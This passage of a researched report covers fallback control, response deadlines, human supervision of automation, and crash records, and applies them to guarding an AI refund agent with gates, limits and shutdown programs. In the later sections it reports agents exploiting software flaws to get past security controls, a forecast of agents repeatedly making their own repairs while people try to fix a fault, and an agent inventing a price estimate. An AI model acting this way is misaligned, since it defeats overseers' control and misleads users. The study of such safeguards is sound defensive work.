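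The robot stayed safe when the team injected faults. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average. The worst case, which determines whether a deadline is met, was almost 150 times longer at 4.13 milliseconds, but this was still less than a tenth of the time between commands. The model behind the safe set described the robot's position with only two numbers, its distance from the path and its angle to the path. The same calculation would be much harder for a car in traffic.

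Control can also switch rapidly back and forth between the trusted and complex controllers. If the trusted controller steers the robot just inside the safe set and immediately hands back control, the complex controller may steer it straight out again. Designers can prevent this by having the trusted controller keep control until the system meets a separate condition, such as coming to a standstill. Another option is a safety filter, which changes each command only as much as safety requires. Jäger and colleagues object that a filter has to solve an optimization problem for every command and, for some systems, may not finish in time.

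### The last moment to brake

A car at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 6 m/s², that is 400/12, or about 33 metres. If an obstacle is 50 metres away and the brakes act instantly, the car can travel for another 17 metres, or 0.83 seconds, before it has to brake.

They never do. If a delay of τ passes between the trigger and full braking, the car is in a safe state only if its distance d from the obstacle satisfies

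d ≥ v²/2a + vτ.

Suppose the trigger comes at 50 metres.

| Delay | Distance covered during the delay | Total distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 33.3 m | Stops 16.7 m short |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | 37.3 m | Stops 12.7 m short |
| 1.5 s | 30 m | 63.3 m | Hits the obstacle at 46 km/h |

With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the module has to trigger when the obstacle is still 63 metres away, but with a delay of 0.2 seconds it can wait until the obstacle is 37 metres away. The car takes 1.3 seconds to cover the difference, and in that time a pedestrian may step back or the complex controller may steer around the obstacle. A faster response therefore also reduces false alarms.

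The calculation is reliable only if its value for a is accurate. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the car needs 67 metres to stop, so braking at 50 metres is too late. A module using a dry-road value would still let the complex controller drive at that distance.

### Deadlines inside a car

ISO 26262 applies the same reasoning to faults in a car's electronics. The 2018 edition divides the time taken to handle a fault into a fault detection time interval and a fault reaction time interval, which correspond closely to the detection delay and the response time. Their sum must fit within the fault tolerant time interval, the equivalent of the time to harm.

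Suppose a fault makes an electric steering motor turn by itself, and engineers find that the car could leave its lane after 200 milliseconds. If a diagnostic test runs every 50 milliseconds and takes 10, the car may need 60 milliseconds to detect the fault. Cutting the motor's power might take another 40, which leaves a margin of 100 milliseconds for errors in the estimates. If a car can't reach a safe state within the interval, the standard allows for emergency operation. For example, a second motor could keep the steering working until the car has stopped.

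A watchdog timer restarts or shuts down a system if its program hangs and fails to reset the timer before it runs out. If the program normally resets a 30-millisecond timer every 10 milliseconds, a crash triggers the restart or shutdown within 30 milliseconds, without any diagnosis. But a program can reset the timer on time while producing wrong results. Stricter watchdogs also reject resets that come too early, or require the program to solve a small problem each time. These checks give more evidence that the program is running properly, but they still can't detect errors such as a car steering in the wrong direction.

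These deadlines are far too short for a person to meet. United Nations Regulation No. 157 covers a slower handover, from automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane while the driver does something else. According to the United Nations (2020), the regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, which is a signal for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the system starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre, normally at least ten seconds after the demand. It switches on the hazard lights and slows the car to a stop, usually within its lane. After a severe failure, the system may start the manoeuvre immediately.

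GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) records that amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s², which the regulation treats as the normal upper limit, takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The system may therefore have to drive for half a kilometre after it signals the driver to take over. Ten seconds' warning is useful for a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, but not for a sudden one, such as a child on the road.

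The regulation covers sudden dangers in other ways. The version that MarkLines publishes requires an active system to manage all situations, including failures. The system also has to keep a minimum distance from the car in front, which the text on Lexploria defines as the automated car's speed multiplied by a minimum time gap. Keeping this distance leaves more time before a collision if something goes wrong. Researchers would need to test with people whether ten seconds is enough for a driver who was reading to take over.

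### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

The US Air Force has used an automatic response called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters since 2014, and its service record is published. The pilot is the complex controller in this case. Pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns, or lose track of which way is up, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery starts the moment the predicted path touches the terrain profile. An autopilot then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the ground is no longer a threat.

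Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) write in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that these systems produce false alarms, that a pilot may misread a warning, and that an unconscious pilot can't respond to one.

A warning achieves little if the person who receives it cannot act. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out at about 17,000 feet, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. *In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016) quotes a timeline of the incident. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student to recover as he passed 12,320 feet, and again two seconds later at 10,800. Just under two seconds after the second call, at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up. The instructor had recognized the danger almost four seconds before the system acted.

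The designers of the collision avoidance system ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Pilots can switch the system off, so it prevents collisions only if they choose to leave it on. During development, one pilot told researchers that a single fly-up with no collision ahead would probably make pilots switch it off.

To find out how late the system could act, the developers had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots rated their anxiety and the timing. From these tests, Hobbs and colleagues report, the developers concluded that pilots don't regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground. Lyons and colleagues call this 1.5-second interval the nuisance budget. The designers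 had to fit every safety margin into it, including those for errors in the map and the predicted path.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article, reports that Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic fly-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in service. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated. The counts are plausible, because the Air Force had expected the system to save ten lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life, based on past accident rates.

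Counting an incident as a save still means judging what would have happened without the system. That's easy when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, but other cases are less clear. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three F-22 incidents. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one. In one of the disputed cases, the system sounded an alert and the pilot pulled up without further help.

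Nuisance fly-ups are less well documented. A pilot from a test squadron told Jaros that the squadron had three in 1,000 flying hours. If 600 aircraft each flew 200 hours a year at that rate, they would have 360 nuisance fly-ups a year. According to AFRL, the system saved ten aircraft between 2014 and July 2020, fewer than two a year. There could be around 200 nuisance fly-ups for every save. This estimate is very rough, since it relies on one pilot's figure and a test squadron's flying is hardly typical. But it suggests that an automatic response can be worth having even if most of its activations are unnecessary, provided each one takes only a few seconds and the pilot can override it.

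The designers aimed for a system that would have prevented up to 98% of past ground collisions of this kind. Auto GCAS does not prevent collisions in the air, which AFRL says account for about 24% of F-16 losses.

The task also suits automation unusually well because mountains don't move, engineers know how an F-16 flies, and one simple manoeuvre gets it out of almost every dive. Engineers have no comparable physical laws for predicting what will happen to a customer database, and an AI agent can damage it in many different ways.

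### Brakes for a software agent

Designers can still ask the Simplex question about each action an agent proposes: if the agent had to stop right after this step, could a simple program or an employee put things right? They could restore a deleted customer database from a tested backup, but not if the agent had deleted the only copy, so that deletion must not go through automatically.

The following figures are hypothetical and use the earlier example of the online shop, where a faulty agent pays out €40 every two seconds and reaches the €4,000 limit after 200 seconds. Each figure is for one measure used alone.

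| Measure | Part of the time budget it changes | Effect in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Permission gate: an action waits for approval | Time to harm starts only after approval | No money moves while a refund waits |
| Rate limit: one refund a minute | Lengthens time to harm | 100 minutes |
| Spending limit: €2,000 in any 24 hours | Lengthens time to harm and caps the daily loss | Just over 24 hours |
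| Staged release: a new version handles 1% of claims at first | Lengthens time to harm | 5.6 hours |
| Reversible transactions: the shop can cancel a payment for 24 hours | Lengthens time to harm | 24 hours and 200 seconds |
| Rollback: the shop restores earlier records or an earlier version of the agent | Lengthens time to harm for records; can shorten response time | Damaged records stay repairable while a clean backup exists |
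| Automatic shutdown if nobody answers an alarm within a minute | Limits response time | 64 seconds at most, including four to cut off access |

Any of these responses can fail because of a detail in how it is set up. Suppose the spending limit applies to each calendar day, and the fault starts 100 seconds before midnight. The agent pays 50 wrong refunds, the limit resets, and it pays another 50 in the next 100 seconds. The shop has lost €4,000 in 200 seconds, as much as it would have lost with no limit. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period prevents this. Several agents with separate limits can also exceed the intended limit together, so the payment system should apply one limit to their total.

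Staged release helps most when detection takes a fixed amount of time. If the log is checked only once an hour, the agent could pay 1,950 wrong refunds in the worst case, but only about 20 if it handles 1% of the claims. Staged release helps much less when detection depends on counting errors. A CUSUM alarm that needs 279 labelled refunds to detect a rise in the error rate to 5% needs the same number however fast the agent handles claims, and about 14 of them will be wrong. The shop then gains time but doesn't save any money. A small release may also include too few claims to reveal a rare kind of failure.

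A permission gate holds a payment until someone approves it, while a reversible transaction goes through after 24 hours unless someone cancels it, so someone still has to find any mistake within that time. The cancellation period suits small refunds because the shop can check them in batches without making each one wait for a decision.

Rollback covers only what the shop controls. The shop can restore its order records from last night's backup, though it will lose this morning's orders unless it kept a log of them. It can't take back a letter that a customer has already read, though a program can send a second letter with an apology. The backup also has to be stored where the agent has no permission to delete it.

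An earlier version of the agent can serve as a fallback, much like the trusted controller in Simplex. If it is ready to run, the shop can switch to it in seconds and investigate later. But nobody has proved the earlier version safe, and it may have the same fault. For example, both versions might misread a new currency code.

Automatically shutting down an agent when nobody answers an alert works like the minimal-risk manoeuvre. If detection takes ten seconds, the system waits a minute for an answer, and withdrawing access takes four seconds, the agent runs for at most 74 seconds after the fault starts and pays 37 wrong refunds, or €1,480. If the shop instead stopped the agent as soon as it detected the fault, it would lose only €280. Waiting a minute is worth the extra loss only if false alarms are common and each stop is expensive. In this example, the wait could not exceed 186 seconds.

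A watchdog can also protect against a failure of the monitor. The shop can give the agent a payment password that expires after 60 seconds and let only the monitor renew it. If the monitor crashes, the agent loses the ability to pay within a minute, even if nobody notices the crash.

Some engineers propose that AI agents respond first when a company's software fails, and call a person only if they can't repair it. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects this to work in many cases. But he worries about cases where the agents' repairs make things worse, and people arrive late to a complicated fault that the agents have complicated further. He imagines people having to fight agents that keep trying to make repairs. This is a forecast and isn't based on an incident of that kind.

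He also gives the best argument for using agents, which is that a controller has to be complex to cope with many different faults. Withdrawing a password can't repair a database, but in Simplex the trusted controller only has to make the system safe, and the repair can wait. A shop could let an agent diagnose a fault and propose repairs while a much simpler program keeps the power to stop everything, including the agent.

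That simple program must be out of the agent's reach. Hochstein cites the recent security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, where agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to get past security controls while pursuing their goals. A spending limit is therefore much stronger when the payment system enforces it than when it is only written in the agent's instructions, which the agent can ignore. The agent might still find a flaw in the payment system.

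### When stopping is the wrong response

Some systems have no safe state in which people can leave them. An aeroplane in a holding circle eventually runs out of fuel, and a car that has stopped in the middle lane of a motorway may be hit from behind. A shop can suspend refunds for a day, but an agent that sends out ambulances can't stop while people keep calling. The fallback then has to be a simpler way of doing the job, such as dispatchers with telephones and a map. This works only if there are enough trained staff and they practise it.

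Other failures finish before any response can interrupt them. An agent may email the shop's customer list to a stranger in less than a second, and neither a backup nor a shutdown can undo the disclosure. Only measures that act beforehand help, such as a permission gate or a block on the agent's access to the list.

Automatic stops can also misfire. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the effects of false alarms in lifts and fighter aircraft. A lift door that reopens for no reason is a small annoyance, so designers can accept many false alarms to avoid crushing someone. An unnecessary fly-up interrupts a fighter's military mission. For the refund shop, an unnecessary stop delays honest customers, and someone who learned what triggers it could set it off on purpose. Shorter stops cause less disruption, and even a very short one can be enough, as the five-second pause in futures trading was during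 the crash of May 2010.

Finally, the stopping mechanism can fail. Hobbs and colleagues mention that, without safeguards, a navigation fault could make Auto GCAS roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks the components it depends on and does not act if one has failed, although this leaves an unconscious pilot unprotected. The shop should do the opposite with refunds and block payments when the monitor fails, because a blocked refund only arrives late, while a wrong manoeuvre can kill a pilot who was flying safely.

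The main system and its protection can also fail together. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports on an F-16 that lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after take-off and crashed in South Korea. In less than 30 seconds, the fault disabled both the navigation system that shows the aircraft's position relative to the horizon and Auto GCAS, which protects pilots who can't tell which way is up. A shop has the same weakness if its agent, monitor and shutdown program all run on one server. The shop can move the shutdown program to another machine and test it every week on an agent that handles fake money.

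## Experiments with human supervisors

Many of the safeguards described so far depend on a person. An employee judges the refunds that a monitor flags, and a driver takes over when a car's automation reaches its limits. The calculations for the refund shop assumed that the employee always judges correctly, but in experiments, people supervising automated systems often make mistakes.

### The ironies of automation

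In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people might do badly at supervising automated systems. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks nobody knows how to automate. The operators then have to handle the rare, difficult cases with less practice than when they ran the plant by hand. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly from one setting to another, but after a long period of only monitoring, he may overshoot and may not be able to tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own action.

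The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to respond to a sudden alarm has no time for this. Automation can even hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, gives an example from 1997, when a Comair airliner with ice on its wings began to roll to the left. The autopilot steered against the roll without warning the pilots, then disconnected when the bank reached 45 degrees. Less than two seconds later the bank was 140 degrees, and the aircraft crashed.

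People step in less often when automation is better, so they get less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Her paper is mainly an argument, though, and doesn't measure how slow or inaccurate people become.

### How long drivers take

Takeover time is how long a driver in an automated car takes to first act, such as by braking or steering, after a request to take control or the appearance of a danger. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The studies gave 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds overall.

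| Difference between conditions in the same study | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device in the hand | 1.33 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 s faster |
| Request by sound instead of only a visual signal (few studies) | 1.41 s faster |

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, partly by choice. They may check the mirrors or adjust the seat first. A fast takeover can therefore be a sign of a dangerous situation, and some studies found that hurried drivers braked or steered too sharply.

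Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested takeovers with no danger ahead. Twenty-six people "drove" along a simulated motorway at 70 mph, and every 30 to 45 seconds the car asked them to take or give up control. The instructions were to do so only when they felt safe. Eriksson's thesis gives the times for taking control:

| | Fastest | Median | Slowest |
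|---|---|---|---|
| No other task | 2.0 s | 4.6 s | 25.8 s |
| Reading | 3.2 s | 6.1 s | 21.0 s |

If a car gives its driver ten seconds to take over and then stops driving, its safety depends on how many drivers need longer than that, and hardly at all on the average time. A log-normal curve, a common shape for reaction times, puts about 4% of takeovers beyond ten seconds when fitted to the median and middle half of the reading drivers' times. The same curve implies that a takeover as slow as 21 seconds should happen about once in 100,000 attempts, but these drivers produced one in roughly 300, so their typical times were a poor guide to their slowest.

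Averages can also leave out the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues note that studies did not count drivers who never reacted, and that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, so they do not recommend a safe takeover time. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton urges designers to accommodate the full range of drivers.

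The usual minimum of ten seconds to take control under UN Regulation No. 157 would thus be too short for some people who were reading. If they don't take over in time, the car stops automatically. This protects them, but not a driver who takes control quickly without having understood the traffic.

### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road

UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, a report by German insurers' accident researchers, shows how large this gap can be. Sixty people aged 20 to 76 used a simulator while doing a very distracting task. After the request to take over, 90% of them had reached each of these points within the time shown:

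| Action | Time |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
| First glances at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 s |

Many drivers therefore probably controlled the car for several seconds before they knew what was behind them or how fast they were going, even though a steering wheel sensor would have recorded a successful takeover.

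People supervising automation may fail to react to a danger even when they are looking straight at it. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. They had received explicit instructions about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers had not understood that they needed to act. After half an hour of faultless driving, they presumably expected the car to steer around the object.

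### Long watches and trusted aids

Bainbridge's case also rested on vigilance experiments, which test how long people can watch for a rare signal. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and report an occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. Bainbridge took such results to mean that nobody can maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That somewhat overstates the results, since Mackworth's observers still caught most of the double steps. But the double steps came far more often than failures do in a good automated system.

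She recommended leaving this kind of watching to automatic alarms, but it is then unclear who will notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's advice without checking it, or to assume that all is well when the aid gives no alarm. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flying task. People who had a very reliable but imperfect aid missed more of the events it failed to report than people who had only the instruments. They also followed wrong advice that contradicted instruments they knew to be correct.

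### Reviewing an agent's work

An employee who reviews an agent's finished work has more time than a driver, but still has to notice that something is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in a third of the tasks, failed the supplied tests in another third, and passed those tests but contained a silent defect in the rest. The instructions made clear that the tests covered only basic functions.

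Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The following table shows how far participants got.

| Step | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
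| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect in that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 (and two more by other routes) |

The largest drop-off was between checking something and checking something relevant. Some participants only asked the agent to check its own code. In five tasks, participants had the evidence on the screen but didn't see what it meant.

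Participants' confidence didn't indicate whether they had reviewed well. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed, but this doesn't show that slower reviewers catch more, since repairing a defect also takes time. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference.

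*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some experienced developers take a similar shortcut and treat test results as guarantees that an agent's code is correct.

People also miss errors in work that requires no programming. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had made up an estimate of the youth price because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

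If the refund shop's employee caught errors at the rate in the programming study, holding flagged refunds would prevent only three or four of the ten wrong refunds each day, instead of nine. She might do better, because comparing a refund with an order is easier than finding a defect in code, and she knows to look closely at flagged refunds. But about 100 of her 109 flagged refunds are correct, so she might get into the habit of approving them.

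### Whether human oversight gives false assurance

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that these policies assume people can do this well, which the evidence mostly contradicts. People are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and they often override it when it is right. The requirement then does harm by making a flawed algorithm look acceptable and letting the agency and the vendor shift the blame to the employee who approved its output.

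A check that catches 39% of errors is still better than none if everything else stays the same. But if the shop, reassured that a person is checking, lets its agent handle twice as many equally difficult claims, the number of wrong refunds that get through will be 2 × 0.61 = 1.22 times what it was with no check. Green's argument depends on whether organizations respond to oversight this way, which laboratory studies of reviewers can't show.

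People sometimes catch failures that no designer foresaw. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had experience of making such decisions and other information about each family, while a driver reading a magazine has no comparable information about the road.

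Another reply is that somebody needs the authority to decide what happens next. A monitor can block a refund, but the shop's manager has to decide whether to compensate the customer or stop using the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) credits human oversight with adding judgement and authority, but how much reviewers can oversee depends on their workload and the evidence they have.

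Neither reply refutes Green's proposal. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review before using the algorithm. Oversight by the hotline staff might meet these requirements, but the reviewers of the aquarium task would not.

### Designs that help, and one that only seemed to

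Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a new display to make errors easier to find. It listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unmet or unknown, and linked it to the evidence in the agent's record. It also listed assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people judged four answers with this display and four with the original. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
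|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers recognized | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts of recognized errors can be calculated from the published averages. Accuracy rose slightly, but only because people rejected fewer correct answers. Reviewers found errors faster but did not find more of them, and they were more confident about the ones they missed. The display showed a green check mark whenever the agent's record wrongly listed a requirement as met, which may have contributed. With only 12 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

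Other changes have better support, such as sending people fewer but well-chosen cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 tasks.

*It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) found that earlier takeover requests let drivers respond more safely to a conflict on the road. Eriksson's thesis cites an experiment in which drivers responded to a failure 1.1 seconds faster on average when they could see how reliable the automation was.

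Practice with feedback may help most. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before doing three more. They fixed 28% of silent defects before the feedback and 51% afterwards. Their checks became more relevant and they were better at interpreting what they found, though they did not check more often. Part of the gain may come from getting used to the tasks.

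A single visible failure had a much shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after code that had failed its tests. When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that even one success can make people relax. An operator could add known errors to an employee's queue to keep her alert, as long as the payment system would never pay them. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. An employee who expects known errors as part of her training might not lose that trust.

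Designers can also reverse the roles, so that the person does the work and the machine steps in. Auto GCAS does this for fighter pilots. For cars, de Winter and colleagues have tested a design in which a camera follows the driver's eyes and automation takes control only if needed. This keeps drivers in practice but saves them much less work.

### What a one-hour session leaves out

Participants in these experiments had good reason to expect failures. Two thirds of the programming tasks began with defective code, compared with one refund in 1,000 at the shop. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took over about a dozen times in each session, and 92 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis tested the same people under several conditions. Real supervisors, who may go months without a failure, would probably do worse. On the other hand, drivers may react less urgently in a simulator than on a road,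 because a simulated crash hurts nobody, and several programmers admitted making less effort because little was at stake.

Most sessions lasted about an hour or less, which is long enough to show attention declining but not to show skills fading over years, one of Bainbridge's main concerns. Laboratory studies also usually measure response time from a takeover request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that many drivers on real roads intervene without one, so researchers have no equivalent starting point.

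Few experiments cover one person supervising many agents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study came closest, with three tasks running at once, but it didn't compare this with supervising a single task. Participants in their later study took nearly four minutes to judge one answer. At that rate, one person can review about 15 answers an hour, while 20 agents that each finish a task every ten minutes produce 120. Sampling the answers or using a good monitor could normally reduce the load. But if a shared fault sets off alarms for all 20 agents at once and each takes four minutes to examine, the supervisor won't get to the last one for 76 minutes.

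## Records from systems in use

Records from systems in use cover real conditions, including how people behave outside an experiment. The longest records contain events that happen only once in many millions of miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, far more than any simulator study covers. The best records also include exposure, which is how much people used the system, measured in miles, hours or actions.

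Without exposure, a count of failures means little. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, separate three things that raise the number of reported incidents. As a formula, their point is

reports = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents that someone reports.

If the online shop's agent handles twice as many refunds as last year, and customers become twice as likely to report an error, the reports quadruple even though the agent is no worse. Most AI systems have no good measure of exposure (how much they are used). For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate it from how many programmers had bookmarked the software on a code-sharing site. Self-driving cars have the best measure, because miles are a consistent unit and some companies publish how many they drive.

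### Crashes per million miles

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars. Waymo divides the number of crashes it reports by its driverless miles and compares that rate with a benchmark for human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
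| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag fired in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human population, but a collision between a Waymo and a human driver usually involves only one Waymo. Dividing human crashes by human miles would therefore make people look almost twice as safe as they are on the measure used for Waymo.

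Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes between human drivers go unreported to police, and raises the benchmark to account for them. Without this adjustment, the injury benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

The figure for serious injuries is less precise than it looks because it rests on so few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply about three serious-injury crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%. For deaths, Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to make a statistically meaningful comparison.

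The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, checked the claim with its own method. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers removed duplicates and events that weren't crashes on public roads, then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes, from all companies, a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 22% of them. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. IIHS also found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than people, very close to Waymo's own figure.

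The results vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The IIHS and Waymo figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and different kinds of crash. The choice of benchmark also matters, because the human injury rate varies much more between cities than Waymo's does. Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

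Crash types hint at when things go wrong. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and these now make up almost half of its injury crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used federal reports from all operators to examine which vehicle hit the other. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. If automated cars brake unusually hard, they may provoke some of the crashes in which they are hit from behind, and the ratio would then make them look safer than they are. A dispatcher can't do much with this information, since every route has other drivers on it.

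### Objections to the benchmark

Gizmodo points out that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research, and that nearly all the driving took place in cities until the company began using freeways in late 2025. The IIHS study largely resolves the concern about authorship. The lack of freeway driving doesn't undermine the claim, because Waymo excludes freeways from both sides of the comparison, but it means the figures don't apply to freeways. They also don't apply to driving in snow, because none of Waymo's cities gets much of it.

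Critics can also object that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. It cites a study of insurance claims, led by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo's collaboration, which found that injury claims for its cars were 90% lower than for recent models and 92% lower than for all cars. Vehicle age therefore explains very little of the gap, but how Waymo's cars compare with sober, attentive drivers is still unknown.

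Empty cars complicate injury comparisons, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the driverless crashes compared with human-driven ones, 28% injured someone, against 66% of the human-driven crashes. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference. These figures measure how often a crash injures someone, not how often crashes happen. Waymo's best answer is that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which an airbag fired fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

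On city streets, Waymo's cars have a lower injury rate than human drivers. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to erase that difference, and none of these objections could account for an error nearly that large.

This record is Waymo's, though. The other companies must report crashes but not mileage, and they don't disclose mileage voluntarily. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox but could not calculate a crash rate for either. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that an industry association has proposed a national data repository, while legislation in Congress has stalled.

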